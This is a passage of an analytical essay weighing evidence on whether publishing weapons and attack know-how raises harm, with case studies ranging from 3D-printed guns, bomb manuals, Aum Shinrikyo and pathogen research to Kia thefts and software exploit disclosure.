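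Kaiapoi police said they had broken up a syndicate that made guns to sell. If one capable person prints guns for others, the buyers need neither the file nor the skill, whereas people who argue from availability tend to assume that an attacker must do the difficult work alone. Schaufelbühl and colleagues found four offers to sell FGC-9s in Europe at €900 to €2,500 each, which was less than the average price of a factory-made sub-machine gun on the dark web.

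In the United States, some of the makers and buyers are too young to buy a gun legally. Everytown describes a 14-year-old in Detroit who ran a printed-gun business from home, and a 13-year-old in Seattle who got a gun from a 14-year-old maker. In Des Moines, prosecutors charged a 16-year-old with attempted murder after a shooting with a printed gun. These cases show that printing a gun no longer takes a high level of skill. They don't prove that the files led to more shootings, because teenagers can also steal guns or borrow them from relatives.

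One American case involved the kind of gun people feared in 2013. In November 2021, agents searched the home of a convicted felon in Wisconsin who traded homemade guns for methamphetamine. They found a working printed pistol that did not set off a certified security metal detector. The ATF calls this the first documented police seizure of such a gun. It came eight years after the Liberator, and nobody had used the pistol in a hijacking.

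### Whether the files mattered in Halle, New York and Myanmar

On 9 October 2019 a gunman tried to force his way into a synagogue in Halle, Germany. When he failed, he shot and killed a passer-by and then a second person at a Turkish restaurant. Schaufelbühl and colleagues say that early reports of partly printed guns in the attack itself were untrue, and that the news outlets later changed their articles. People nevertheless often cite the attack as the first terrorist shooting with printed guns.

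3D printing played a small part in the gunman's preparations. His manifesto describes six firearms, five of them homemade, and some of those had minor printed parts such as a grip. But his two homemade sub-machine guns followed a design by Philip Luty, a British campaigner who published it in a how-to book and died in 2011, before the Liberator was released. Published instructions therefore contributed to the attack, but it did not require a 3D printer.

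The gunman could probably have attacked without homemade weapons, since he also had a factory-made gun. He chose them largely to prove to other extremists that they worked. Publication seems to have shaped his choice of weapon and perhaps part of his motive. If his homemade guns were less reliable than those he might otherwise have used, that choice may have saved lives.

The December 2024 killing in New York of Brian Thompson, chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, is much closer to what people feared in 2013. Prosecutors say the accused, Luigi Mangione, used a ghost gun with a printed silencer, according to CBS News. Everytown says the frame was also printed. Many Americans first heard of printed guns through this case.

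In this case, a partly printed gun apparently did kill the intended victim. It combined a printed frame with factory-made parts, unlike the all-plastic pistol that politicians had warned about. Thompson's killer shot him on a street, where there was no metal detector to avoid. An ordinary pistol, which most American adults can legally buy, would have worked just as well.

The files may still have helped the killer by letting him make a gun with no serial number or record of sale, and a silencer without the required federal approval. It is not known whether he would have gone ahead without the files. The most cautious reading is that they made the killing easier to prepare in secret but were not necessary for it.

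The files probably mattered most in Myanmar, where opponents of the military government have used FGC-9s in the civil war. The rebels had little access to ordinary guns, and the FGC-9 was cheap and good enough for ambushes.

Insurgents have often managed without 3D printers. The Polish resistance built sub-machine guns in a secret workshop in Warsaw during the Second World War, and Chechen fighters made their own for about $100 each. Without printed guns, rebels in Myanmar might have done something similar, though probably in smaller numbers and with more skilled labour. Whether arming them was harmful depends on what one thinks of the rebellion, and many people in the printed-gun community are proud that printed guns helped arm them.

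Myanmar also shows that a count of incidents can be a poor measure of the amount of violence. The war there appears to account for only two of the 186 cases in the dataset: a report that rebels were using FGC-9s and a video that allegedly shows one in combat.

### Why the rise came late

The designs improved a great deal. In *Investigating the availability of 3D-printed firearm designs on the clear web*, Schaufelbühl, Szwed and colleagues (2023) recorded 2,133 listings on seven ordinary websites between early 2021 and April 2023. Many were copies or variants, leaving about 1,000 distinct designs. The listings came from only 45 accounts and folders, although Everytown refers to 2,100 "places online". All-plastic guns were the most common type at first, but by the end they made up about 270 listings, compared with roughly 320 for hybrids and 1,544 for frames and receivers that take factory-made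 parts.

The number of listings rose in 2019, dipped in 2020 and then rose sharply at about the same time as seizures. These dates are rough because each is the date someone posted a file on a particular site. People often repost files after a site deletes them, so some apparently new listings were old designs.

One good design may matter more than the number of designs available. The FGC-9, released in 2020, appeared in 46 of the 64 cases in which Schaufelbühl and colleagues found hybrids. Downloads are evidently a poor guide to how many guns people will make. All-plastic guns appeared in only 14 cases, even though the all-plastic Liberator had about 100,000 early downloads, while one popular site claims a little over 15,000 for a hybrid pistol, according to Everytown.

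Printers also became cheaper and easier to use. Defense Distributed's second-hand machine cost $8,000 in 2013. Ten years later, about half of the 106 printers police had found in the reported cases came from one budget range, whose basic model cost around €200. Lower prices must have helped, but they reduce the cost of every kind of printed gun, especially all-plastic ones such as the Liberator. If price had been the main obstacle, police should have found many more Liberators.

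The effect of online help is harder to separate from that of better designs, because the same people supplied both. By early 2023, one forum for sharing files and advice had about 74,000 members. Designers tested one another's work before release and wrote detailed instructions, and experienced builders helped beginners with their mistakes. When YouTube and Reddit restricted this material, the community moved to other sites. This help can pass on some of the tacit knowledge that a file lacks, so it probably enabled more people to finish a working gun, though none of the datasets measures how many more.

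More attentive policing also explains part of the rise. Since October 2023 the ATF has trained more than 1,000 police officers, prosecutors and others to identify privately made firearms and conversion devices. Schaufelbühl and colleagues say that police have published more reports on printed guns since 2021 and that press coverage has increased in turn. But finds of all-plastic guns rose much more slowly than finds of the better designs, which suggests that attention isn't the whole explanation, because it should have raised both at about the same rate. This evidence isn't conclusive, since an officer can more easily mistake an all-plastic gun for a toy.

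Better designs explain less in the United States than elsewhere. Americans could download a design for an AR-15 rifle receiver before the Liberator existed, and could legally buy the remaining parts. Early receivers were worse than later ones, but most Americans also had little reason to print one, because they could buy a complete gun or a kit. A lawyer at Giffords, another gun-control group, told WYSU that printed guns had mattered less where guns were easier to get and were "growing most rapidly" where the laws were strongest. The higher rates in Canada and Australia fit that account, although police publicise such cases more in some countries than in others.

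Few 3D-printed guns appeared in American records at first because ordinary guns were easy to get. Ordinary guns did not become scarce, so the rise after 2020 more likely came from the restrictions on kits and the better designs. In Europe and Oceania, where people could not easily buy the factory-made parts, the arrival of a reliable hybrid design probably mattered most.

This shortens the quiet period on which the argument from availability relies. Europeans without access to regulated parts have had the FGC-9 only since 2020, which gives about six years of evidence for that weapon. By the same calculation as before, six years without an attack that killed a hundred people give an upper bound of 0.5 such attacks a year, about twice the bound for thirteen years.

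## Earlier cases of published weapons knowledge

Six years is a short record, but people published instructions for weapons long before anyone could print a gun. Bomb manuals have been sold openly in the United States for more than fifty years, and millions of people have owned one. Far fewer people could use published work on nuclear or biological weapons, though people feared much greater harm from it.

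### The Anarchist Cookbook

William Powell was 19 and furious about the Vietnam War when he compiled a book on explosives, weapons, sabotage and drugs from Army manuals, pamphlets and survival guides in the New York Public Library. *The Anarchist Cookbook* appeared in 1971 and has sold at least two million copies, counting downloads, according to the Los Angeles Times' *William Powell, author of counterculture manifesto ‘The Anarchist Cookbook’, dies at 66* (2017). The FBI took note of the book but decided that intervening would only increase demand for it. Powell came to regret writing it and in the late 1970s asked the publisher to withdraw it, but the publisher held the copyright and refused.

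Powell added no new knowledge, so the book is a fair test of whether repackaging public information does harm. A scholar of such manuals, writing in Oxford University Press' *The legacy of William Powell and The Anarchist Cookbook* (2017), thinks it mostly did not. Investigators have very rarely proved that the book led to a crime. Only a handful of the millions who read such manuals ever try the instructions, and they almost never succeed. Journalists often connect the book with Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, with the Columbine school shooters, and with Jared Loughner, who shot Representative Gabrielle Giffords in 2011. The scholar calls it "a complete falsehood" that the book was the source of such murders. Loughner used a pistol he had bought in a shop, so the book is very unlikely to have been the source of his attack.

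In a comment on the essay, a reader objected that, although libraries held the same material, putting it in one book made it "much more convenient" for someone with bad intentions. This is a claim about marginal risk, which can't be settled with sales figures or a list of the book's owners.

Court records tie some other bombers to the book more closely. The US Department of Justice (1997) cites one bomb-maker who had read it and another who consulted it, along with similar texts, in a police academy library. The FBI considered much of the book inaccurate but found that the chapter on explosives "appears to be accurate in most respects". Inaccurate instructions therefore can't fully explain why so few readers became bombers, and most readers presumably never wanted to bomb anything.

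### The Justice Department's 1997 review

In 1996, a year after the Oklahoma City bombing, Congress ordered the Justice Department to study bomb-making information. Officials searched for manuals, and criminal investigators reviewed their files to see whether bombers had used such manuals.

Manuals were easy to find. A cursory search of the Library of Congress turned up at least 50 publications, the FBI's explosives unit had another 48, and a single website listed more than 110 texts.

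It was harder to establish whether the manuals had mattered, but in two cases investigators knew what the text had contributed. The clearest case came from Topeka, Kansas, where a suspect admitted building a bomb from details in a *Reader's Digest* article about the hunt for a judge's murderer. In Oklahoma, the FBI arrested a couple and an associate who were following one manual and had turned to a second for a part of the device that the first did not cover.

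In many other cases, investigators knew only that the suspect owned a manual. After the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, they found manuals copied from American books among the possessions of people connected with the attack, and the Justice Department inferred that the plotters had consulted them. But the main bomb-maker, Ramzi Yousef, had studied engineering and, by most accounts, trained in a militant camp. Possession is weaker evidence of use than the Department suggested when it called it "strong circumstantial evidence", because people who plan bombings would probably own books about bombs whether or not the books helped.

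The ATF counted at least 30 bombings and four attempted bombings between 1985 and June 1996 in which investigators recovered instructions that the suspects had got from the internet. That is a small share of the thousands of bombings in those years, but police never solved many of them and so had no suspect's home to search for instructions.

The FBI also found that bombings had increased almost fourfold between 1984 and 1994. The Department admitted that it had no data on what share of the increase, "if any", came from easier access to instructions. The internet can't explain much of it, since few Americans were online at home before 1994, and the *Cookbook* had already been on sale for 13 years by 1984. The Department still expected manuals to keep playing a significant role in terrorism. The cases it had collected made that plausible, but they didn't show how many bombings would have happened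 without the manuals.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online*, Congress later made it a crime to teach bomb-making with the intent that the lesson be used in a federal crime of violence, or to teach it to a particular student who the teacher knows is planning such a crime. Publishing a manual for the general public without that intent remained legal.

### Inspire and the Boston bombing

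Al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen launched an English-language online magazine called *Inspire* in 2010, partly because its sympathisers in the West could no longer travel easily to training camps. *Online Jihadi Instructional Content*, by Conway, Parker and Looney, counts 34 instructional guides in the magazine's first 15 issues, 12 of them about bombs. The bomb guides were written for beginners and had about 32 pictures each, so they were a more serious attempt at teaching than Powell's book with its crude drawings.

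On 15 April 2013, the brothers Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev set off two bombs near the finish line of the Boston Marathon, killing three people and injuring hundreds. They had been conspiring since at least February, according to the charges in the US Department of Justice's *Federal Grand Jury Returns 30-Count Indictment Related To Boston Marathon Explosions*. Prosecutors alleged that Dzhokhar had downloaded the first issue of *Inspire*, which explained how to make a bomb of the same general type as those used. Talking Points Memo's *Feds* noted that prosecutors did not allege any overseas influence.

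At the 2015 trial, a prosecutor suggested that Dzhokhar had learned to build the bombs from the magazine, The Intercept (2015) reported. An FBI bomb expert read the instructions to the jury and testified that the device was "not too difficult" to build, according to Fox News.

Prosecutors had earlier argued almost the opposite. In a May 2014 court filing, they called the bombs relatively sophisticated and said the brothers would have had difficulty making them without training or help. No helper was ever identified. Dzhokhar's lawyers, who admitted that he had taken part, disputed how much the files on his computer proved. They also wanted more attention given to the computer habits of Tamerlan and his wife, WGBH (2015) reported.

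Conway and colleagues say most analysts accept that the *Inspire* article was the basis for the bombs. That seems right, but we don't know what the brothers would have done without it. Other instructions were online, and the brothers had a pistol, which they used to kill a police officer three days after the bombing. The article may have saved them time, or made a bombing look manageable when they would otherwise have chosen something simpler.

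MI5 made a stronger claim about the magazine in evidence that a parliamentary committee published in 2014. It said that people involved in at least seven of ten attacks planned in Britain since 2010 had read *Inspire*, and that the magazine had "significantly enhanced the capability" of individuals in four of them. The second figure is more useful because it concerns what plotters could do, not just what they had read. But MI5 did not publish its reasoning, so outsiders can't tell whether it considered what else those plotters might have read.

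In *From Inspire to Rumiyah*, Zekulin listed the tactics that jihadist magazines had recommended and looked for them in 166 plots and attacks in 14 Western democracies. Some of the tactics appeared after publication, but often only after considerable time, and he concluded that the instructions had not resonated with readers in real time. This is good evidence against an immediate wave of imitation, but weaker evidence that the instructions had no effect. The Boston bombing came almost three years after the article, which could have seemed harmless in 2012.

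### What people can learn from a manual

The political scientist Michael Kenney spent five months in Britain and Spain interviewing militants, police and intelligence analysts. He describes this fieldwork in the National Institute of Justice's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010), where he uses Greek terms to distinguish two kinds of knowledge. *Techne* is technical knowledge that someone can write down as explicit steps. *Mētis* is much the same as tacit knowledge, and readers of a manual can get it only by practising.

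In one comparison, Kenney looks at two British plots. The men who bombed London's transport system in 2005, whom he describes as petty criminals, killed 52 people and themselves. Those who attempted the failed car bombings in London and Glasgow two years later included medical doctors. Their education evidently did not make up for their lack of bomb-making skill. Two of the 2005 bombers had trained in Pakistan, but two plots are too few to prove that training made the difference.

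Practical knowledge also includes how to live in a place without attracting attention. Two of the September 11 hijackers had trained in Afghanistan and fought in Bosnia, but could not cope with learning English and learning to fly in California. Al-Qaeda replaced them as pilots with men who had lived in Germany for years.

The noise and smell of practising with explosives may alert a plotter's neighbours, but a bomb that hasn't been tested may fail in the attack. Kenney (2010), in *Beyond the Internet*, concluded that the internet was of limited use for teaching terrorists this kind of practical skill, which may be why al-Qaeda had not made more use of it.

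Anne Stenersen, a researcher at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, largely agreed at first. In *The Internet* (2008), she described jihadist websites as a "resource bank" that sympathisers maintained for themselves, rather than the virtual training camp others had feared.

Stenersen later examined an online explosives course that an anonymous instructor opened on a jihadist forum in April 2011. In *‘Bomb-making for Beginners’*, she found that the discussion had over 19,000 views, but only 58 members ever posted, nine posted regularly and six answered the exam. The course ended after a month when the instructor disappeared. Nobody outside the forum knows whether any students built anything.

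She also examined a group in Ohio that wanted to fight American troops in Iraq and had collected training videos and manuals. They couldn't learn from the material on their own or tell which of it was suitable for beginners, so they looked for a trainer and found a man who was working for the FBI.

But some people have built bombs without a teacher. McVeigh, who killed 168 people, reportedly got ideas from far-right books and experimented on an abandoned farm. In 2011, Anders Breivik killed eight people with a bomb in Oslo and then shot 69 on the island of Utøya. He claimed to have spent 200 hours finding and studying instructions online and two months making explosives. Written sources can be enough for someone that patient, but few such people want to kill.

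Stenersen thought the forum's main strength was its interaction, since better technical material was available elsewhere. A teacher can tell beginners where to start, which is a major hurdle, and answer questions when something goes wrong. But the courses depended on one or two instructors who might vanish. She thought the threat would grow if jihadist groups taught online as systematically as commercial distance-learning companies do. Her evidence supports the argument from availability for static texts but counts against extending it to a tutor that is always online. This is relevant now that some attackers have used chatbots.

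### The hydrogen bomb article and the Nth Country Experiment

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small left-wing magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to secrets and had pieced the explanation together from public sources and interviews. He wanted to show that nuclear secrecy mainly kept citizens out of the debate. The government went to court, and in March Judge Robert Warren blocked publication. Warren feared the article could help a medium-sized country get a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he did not think it would let someone build one at home.

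In September a Madison newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher who had worked out much the same thing as Morland, and the government dropped its case the next day. *The Progressive* ran Morland's article in its November issue.

Since Morland's article appeared, the only new countries to claim a hydrogen bomb test have been India, in 1998, and North Korea, in 2016 and 2017. Many outside experts doubt India's claim and North Korea's first one. No public evidence shows that either country got anything important from the article. Both had large state programmes and had already built ordinary atomic bombs, which a country needs before it can make a hydrogen bomb. The article could therefore have helped only a few governments, and its harmlessness is weak evidence of what happens when useful instructions reach millions of people.

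The Nth Country Experiment is better evidence of how far public knowledge can take someone. In 1964 the Livermore laboratory in California, which designs American nuclear weapons, asked newly qualified physicists with no weapons experience to design an atomic bomb from unclassified sources. "Nth country" meant whichever country might be next to get the bomb. Three people took part, never more than two at a time. To test an idea, they described an experiment on paper, and laboratory staff told them what the result would have been.

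They chose the harder of the two basic approaches because the easier one seemed too simple to impress anybody. By 1967 they had a design that the laboratory's experts judged credible, with an explosive force comparable to the Hiroshima bomb's.

More than half a century ago, good physicists could design a nuclear weapon without seeing a secret design. Unlike an isolated group, they had experts who answered their questions accurately and told them when an idea failed. The experiment fits the view that materials are the bottleneck in making a nuclear weapon, but it couldn't measure how hard it would have been to build one, because the physicists never had to obtain nuclear material or build anything.

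Amateurs have got nowhere near that far. The US Department of Justice knew of about 117 threats to set off a nuclear device between 1970 and 1997. Roughly half included sketches, phrases or other information from public sources, including thrillers, which made some of the threats more convincing. But the Department knew of no working device that anyone had built from published information. Stenersen recounts that in 2001 José Padilla, an American al-Qaeda recruit, proposed building a nuclear bomb from instructions he had found online. His superiors told him to plan a conventional attack instead.

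### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, had about 10,000 followers in Japan, a lot of money, and several members with scientific training. From 1990 it tried to make biological and chemical weapons, using scientific literature.

Its biological programme failed. The cult tried to spread botulinum toxin, apparently without making anyone ill. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo, and neighbours complained about the smell. Scientists later examined a stored sample and found that it matched a harmless strain used in animal vaccines.

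Its chemical programme produced the nerve agent sarin, which members released in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, killing eight people. In March 1995 they released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing at least 13 and injuring thousands. The death toll would probably have been far higher if the sarin had been purer and the method of release less crude.

*Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), by Richard Danzig and colleagues, is the most detailed study of the cult's weapons and draws on interviews with imprisoned members. It concludes that the cult found chemical weapons easier to make than biological ones, and that the leader's control gave the programmes money but also misdirected them. It also warns against taking too much comfort from the failures. The cult had accidents and setbacks in its chemical work too, but kept going until it succeeded.

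People on both sides can cite Aum. The cult failed to make a working biological weapon despite having large sums of money, scientific training and public literature, but a capable chemist in the group used published chemistry to make a chemical weapon. Aum also tried to mass-produce a Russian assault rifle. It had a sample to copy and a factory with computer-controlled machine tools, but by most accounts it completed only one gun.

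Smaller groups had also sought poisons. In the early 1990s, four members of a Minnesota anti-tax group learned to make ricin from a mail-order pamphlet, according to the US Department of Justice. They were still discussing which officials to target when the FBI arrested them. The pamphlet probably did help them obtain a poison, though they hadn't shown that they could deliver it to a victim.

### The disputes over pathogen research

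In January 2001, news broke that Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive for mice had accidentally created a mousepox virus that killed even many vaccinated animals. They published the work in the *Journal of Virology*. Mousepox doesn't infect people, but critics feared that someone might alter smallpox in a similar way.

In 2005 American scientists published the final part of the genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed about 50 million people, and reported that they had rebuilt the live virus. A US government advisory board on biosecurity had supported publication. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the computer scientist Bill Joy called publishing the sequence "extremely foolish" in the *New York Times* and likened the sequence to the design of a weapon.

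The dispute over H5N1 bird flu in 2011 was fiercer. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had made versions of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The same board first advised both teams to leave out details that would let others repeat the work. In March 2012, after seeing revised papers, it voted unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing Fouchier's. Both appeared in full within months. Critics feared a laboratory accident as well as an attack, and flu researchers paused this kind of work for about a year.

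No known attack has used any of this research. Some of the results have helped vaccine researchers and people who track new flu strains. The virus reconstructed in 2005 may be less dangerous now than it was in 1918, because many people have some immunity to related strains.

The absence of attacks since then deserves only modest weight. By the 3/T rule, even 25 years without an attack since the mousepox paper are compatible with a rate of about one attack every eight years. Few people had the training and laboratories to repeat these experiments, and hardly any of them wanted to cause an epidemic. The FBI attributed the one deadly anthrax attack on record in the United States, in 2001, to Bruce Ivins, an Army microbiologist who had worked with anthrax for decades. Ivins died before any trial, and an expert panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove the case. If the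 FBI was right, the attacker already had the expertise and did not need a publication to tell him what to do.

### The tacit-knowledge explanation

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, gives the best-known explanation of why written knowledge has not been enough. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed dozens of people at American weapons laboratories. Designers told them that computer models only approximated a nuclear explosion, so designers had to judge when to trust the results. New designers acquired that judgement over years of working beside experienced ones.

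MacKenzie and Spinardi also compared national programmes. The United States took about three years to build its first bomb during the Second World War. The Soviet Union had detailed information about the American design from the spy Klaus Fuchs but took four years after the war. Britain took more than five, even though some of its scientists had worked on the American project. The Soviet Union and Britain should have been much faster than the United States if a design were most of what a country needed.

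They concluded from this that if designers stopped testing weapons and retired without training successors, some of the skill would disappear, and nuclear weapons would become partly "uninvented". People could reinvent them, but would have to relearn things that no document contains.

The interviews are good evidence that expert designers rely on judgement, but the designers had a motive to stress it, since the end of the Cold War was threatening their budgets and tests. The comparison between countries is weaker evidence, because the Soviet Union and Britain also had to find uranium and build reactors, which takes years even with a good design. The Nth Country physicists produced a credible design without an apprenticeship. A crude bomb probably needs much less tacit knowledge than the compact, reliable weapons that American designers were making in the 1990s.

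Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley made a similar argument about biological weapons in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), drawing partly on interviews with former weapons scientists. Living organisms vary, and small differences in handling can ruin a batch, so written protocols leave out a lot that matters. When the Soviet Union moved production of an anthrax weapon to a new plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, the staff had the protocols but still needed experienced people from the older sites and several years of work to make the process succeed.

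Ouagrham-Gormley argues that teams hold this knowledge as much as individuals do, so management matters too. Iraq's biological programme had years of government support but made only crude agents, in a climate of fear and rivalry that discouraged people from sharing problems. Aum chose people for their loyalty and kept its work secret even from many of its own members. Secrecy helps a programme avoid detection, but it also cuts scientists off from colleagues who could point out their mistakes.

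This is strong evidence that a protocol alone does not give a new group a working weapon, because Stepnogorsk used the same protocol throughout and succeeded only after experienced people arrived. The implications for terrorists are less clear. The Soviet Union wanted large quantities of a weapon that would keep in storage and survive delivery by missile. Killing a few dozen people is easier, so the failures of state programmes may make terrorists' task look harder than it is.

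### How kits, automation and teaching lower the barrier

Tacit knowledge is a barrier only while people need it, and much technology is designed to make skill unnecessary. Gautam Mukunda, Kenneth Oye and Scott Mohr pointed out in *What Rough Beast?* (2009) that this "deskilling", as they called it, is an explicit aim of synthetic biology, which tries to make living things easier to engineer. Biologists once prepared the materials for routine DNA work by hand, and beginners often failed. Now they can buy a kit with premixed solutions and a short instruction sheet, or pay a company to make the DNA. Robots can handle repetitive steps that used to require a steady hand.

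MacKenzie and Spinardi similarly accepted that later designers of nuclear weapons have advantages the first ones lacked. They have cheap computers and commercial equipment, and they know from the start that a bomb is possible.

Teaching has improved as well. The *Journal of Visualized Experiments* began publishing films of laboratory methods in 2006 because scientists often couldn't reproduce a technique from its written description. A film shows the movements and what a successful result looks like, so a stranger can copy some of what had been tacit knowledge. The printed-gun community's guides and online help had much the same effect.

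Defenders of the tacit-knowledge view reasonably reply that a kit removes the need for skill only in the step it covers. When the whole process fails, someone still has to work out why, and kits give beginners little practice at that. Nobody sells a kit for the later stages of making a weapon. Aum's rifle factory had modern machines but produced almost nothing.

How far the barrier has fallen therefore depends on the task and on whether a beginner can now get help diagnosing failures. The Livermore staff gave their physicists this help, and the forum's students lost it when their instructor vanished. Case histories from before such help was common can't settle how far the barrier has fallen.

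### Missing cases

Aum's biological attacks show how easily failures go unnoticed. The cult made several attempts between 1990 and 1995, but police learned what these were only after the subway attack, when they arrested and questioned cult members. Neighbours who complained about a smell in 1993 did not know that it came from an attempted mass murder. Even after the gas attack in Matsumoto killed people, police spent months suspecting a local man whose own wife had been badly injured by the gas.

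If a wealthy cult could fail repeatedly without anyone noticing, the failures of individuals who try to follow a manual and give up will almost never be recorded. Those failures would support the tacit-knowledge explanation if researchers could count them, but they would also be a warning that more people are trying than the number of attacks suggests. Intelligence agencies know of some other plots and keep the details secret.

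The cases people remember are not a representative sample. The Boston case is famous because the bombs went off, and the *Progressive* case because the government sued. People could conclude that manuals are dangerous if they looked only at bombings, or that officials panic over nothing if they looked only at censorship disputes. The 1997 review started with crimes and looked for books connected to them, so it could not show how many owners of the same books had harmed nobody.

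Officials and editors had also decided beforehand what the public would see. The US government still classifies the engineering details of its nuclear weapons, and the biosecurity board reviewed the 1918 and H5N1 papers before they appeared. What officials and editors held back may partly explain the calm that followed publication.

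## Methods whose spread was followed by a measured rise in harm

Car thefts, hacking attempts and suicides, unlike bombings and nerve-gas attacks, are common enough for researchers to compare the months before and after a method became widely known. Studies have measured rises in all three, and these studies are the strongest evidence against the argument from availability. Their findings differ on whether total harm rose or people only changed their method or timing.

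### Kia and Hyundai thefts

Many Kias and Hyundais sold in the United States over the past fifteen years lacked an immobilizer, a device that stops the engine from starting without the right key. Immobilizers were standard on only 17% of the two makes' 2011 models, compared with 92% of other brands', according to IIHS's *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles*. Thieves in Milwaukee, Wisconsin, learned a simple way to steal these cars. Theft claims for the two makes in Wisconsin were over 30 times higher in 2021 than in 2019, according to HLDI (2021), an institute that compiles American insurance claims.

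Teenagers in Milwaukee filmed themselves stealing the cars, and some of the videos were reportedly online by 2021, but the videos became popular nationally only in June 2022. If availability were all that mattered, that popularity should have changed little, because the technique had already been public for months.

In *Information Spread through Social Media and Engagement in Crime*, Rollins (2024) compared thefts of Kias and Hyundais with thefts of other makes in 60 American cities from January 2021 to August 2023. Before June 2022 the two moved in parallel. Over the next 15 months, thefts of Kias and Hyundais rose by 656% relative to other makes, from about 10 a month in an average city to about 75. Rollins estimates that there were roughly 64,000 extra thefts in total. The sample leaves out Milwaukee, Denver and Los Angeles, where thieves seem to have learned the technique from one another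 before videos of it took off.

Insurance records also show a rise in thefts. Fox Business' *Hyundai, Kia car thefts up more than 1,000% since 2020* reports that thieves took Kias and Hyundais about as often as other makes before 2020. Fox LA's article of the same title reports 11.2 theft claims per 1,000 insured Kias and Hyundais in the first half of 2023, compared with 1.6 per 1,000 for other makes.

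Thieves might simply have switched from other cars. To check, Rollins split the cities by how many Facebook friendships their residents had with people in Milwaukee, since people with friends there were more likely to come across the videos. These are the average monthly thefts per 10,000 residents:

| Cities | Makes | Before June 2022 | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| More connected to Milwaukee | Kia and Hyundai | 0.22 | 1.76 |
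| More connected to Milwaukee | All others | 3.57 | 3.51 |
| Less connected to Milwaukee | Kia and Hyundai | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Less connected to Milwaukee | All others | 4.43 | 4.15 |

In the more connected cities, thefts of other makes barely fell, so nearly all the Kia and Hyundai thefts were additional. In the less connected cities, thefts of other makes fell by about half as much as Kia and Hyundai thefts rose, so some thieves there may have switched. Across a larger set of 825 police departments, total car theft rose 22% more in the more connected places than in the less connected. Rollins found no significant change in violent or drug crime.

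Fortune (2023) reports that car thefts began rising during the pandemic, and not only for these makes. A general rise doesn't explain Rollins' result, because it would have affected the other makes too.

A more serious difficulty is that the videos both taught people how to steal cars and made stealing one a way to get attention online. Arrests for car theft rose clearly among people aged 18 to 25 but not detectably among those aged 31 to 35. This fits the attention explanation, although younger people were also more likely to see the videos. Rollins couldn't separate the effect of the instructions from the effect of the attention. Someone who reads a manual alone has no audience, so the instructions by themselves would probably have had a smaller effect.

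The instructions must have had some effect, because attention alone would not have led thieves to the cars with this weakness. The manufacturers offered a software upgrade that blocked the technique, and thefts of whole vehicles were 64% lower among cars that had it.

### Software flaws and attack code

Car owners could do little at first when they learned their cars were easy to steal. Software makers can usually fix a published flaw much faster, so publishing a software flaw could either increase or reduce attacks.

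Disclosing a software flaw that attackers already exploit can bring in many more attackers. In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) used records from 11 million computers to find 18 zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploited before anyone disclosed them. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and 15 of the 18 flaws had affected fewer than 1,000 of the computers. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000 times.

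That figure is the top of the range, and it counts different malicious files, not victims. Some of the files were probably repackaged copies, though Bilge and Dumitras doubted that copying could explain such a large increase. They compared attacks on each flaw only with earlier attacks on the same flaw. All 18 were also flaws that attackers already valued, and most published flaws attract much less interest.

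An earlier study, *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006), did compare different kinds of flaw. It recorded attacks on 14 decoy computers during nine short periods in 2002 and 2003 and matched them to 328 flaws. When a company released a fix for a flaw that nobody had publicised, attacks spiked and then gradually declined. The likely reason is that the fix itself revealed the flaw, and attacks fell as more users installed it. When the flaw was already public, a fix reduced attacks. The spike therefore came with new information, as someone arguing from availability would expect. But decoys attract mostly indiscriminate attacks, so the study provides little evidence about attackers who pick a particular victim.

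*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) used 2.4 billion security alerts from 960 firms to compare security flaws that the finder announced to everyone at once with flaws that the finder first reported privately. Immediate disclosure made attacks start sooner and reach more of the firms, but the total number of attacks was about the same. Mitra and Ransbotham write in LSE Business Review that attacks also ended sooner, apparently because firms put defences in place faster.

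This is the best evidence that publication can move harm around without adding to it. It doesn't show that publication was harmless, because both groups of flaws eventually became public. The same number of attacks could also do more damage when spread over more firms, some of which had not had time to prepare.

Publishing working attack code goes further than describing a flaw, because people who can't write the code can still run it. A gun file for a finished design is similar in that respect. The seventh volume of Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction* covers almost 60,000 flaws published from 2017 to 2020. It found public attack code for 6.5% of them, attacks on 3.7%, and both for 1.3%. These figures imply that attackers used about 20% of the flaws with public code and 2.6% of those without it. Among the flaws attackers used, those with public code saw nearly 15 times as much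 activity, across six times as many organisations. When the code came out before the fix, attacks came 98 days earlier on average.

The code probably does not account for the whole difference, because people tend to write attack code for flaws in popular software, which attackers would want to exploit anyway. An outside institute analysed the data from Kenna Security, which sold a service for deciding which flaws to fix first. The analysts ruled out that defenders were merely noticing attacks sooner, but they did not match flaws with code to equally attractive flaws without it. About two-thirds of the exploited flaws had no known public code, and Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start* points out that many attacks don't require any.

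Attackers never exploit most published security flaws. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted 1.4 newly exploited flaws for every 100 newly published in the first half of 2026, down from 2.7 in late 2023. The ratio fell because publication, driven largely by AI-assisted searches, was growing much faster than exploitation. In mid-November 2026, when the year's total had passed 100,000 published flaws, VulnCheck still put the exploited share at about 1.4%, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026).

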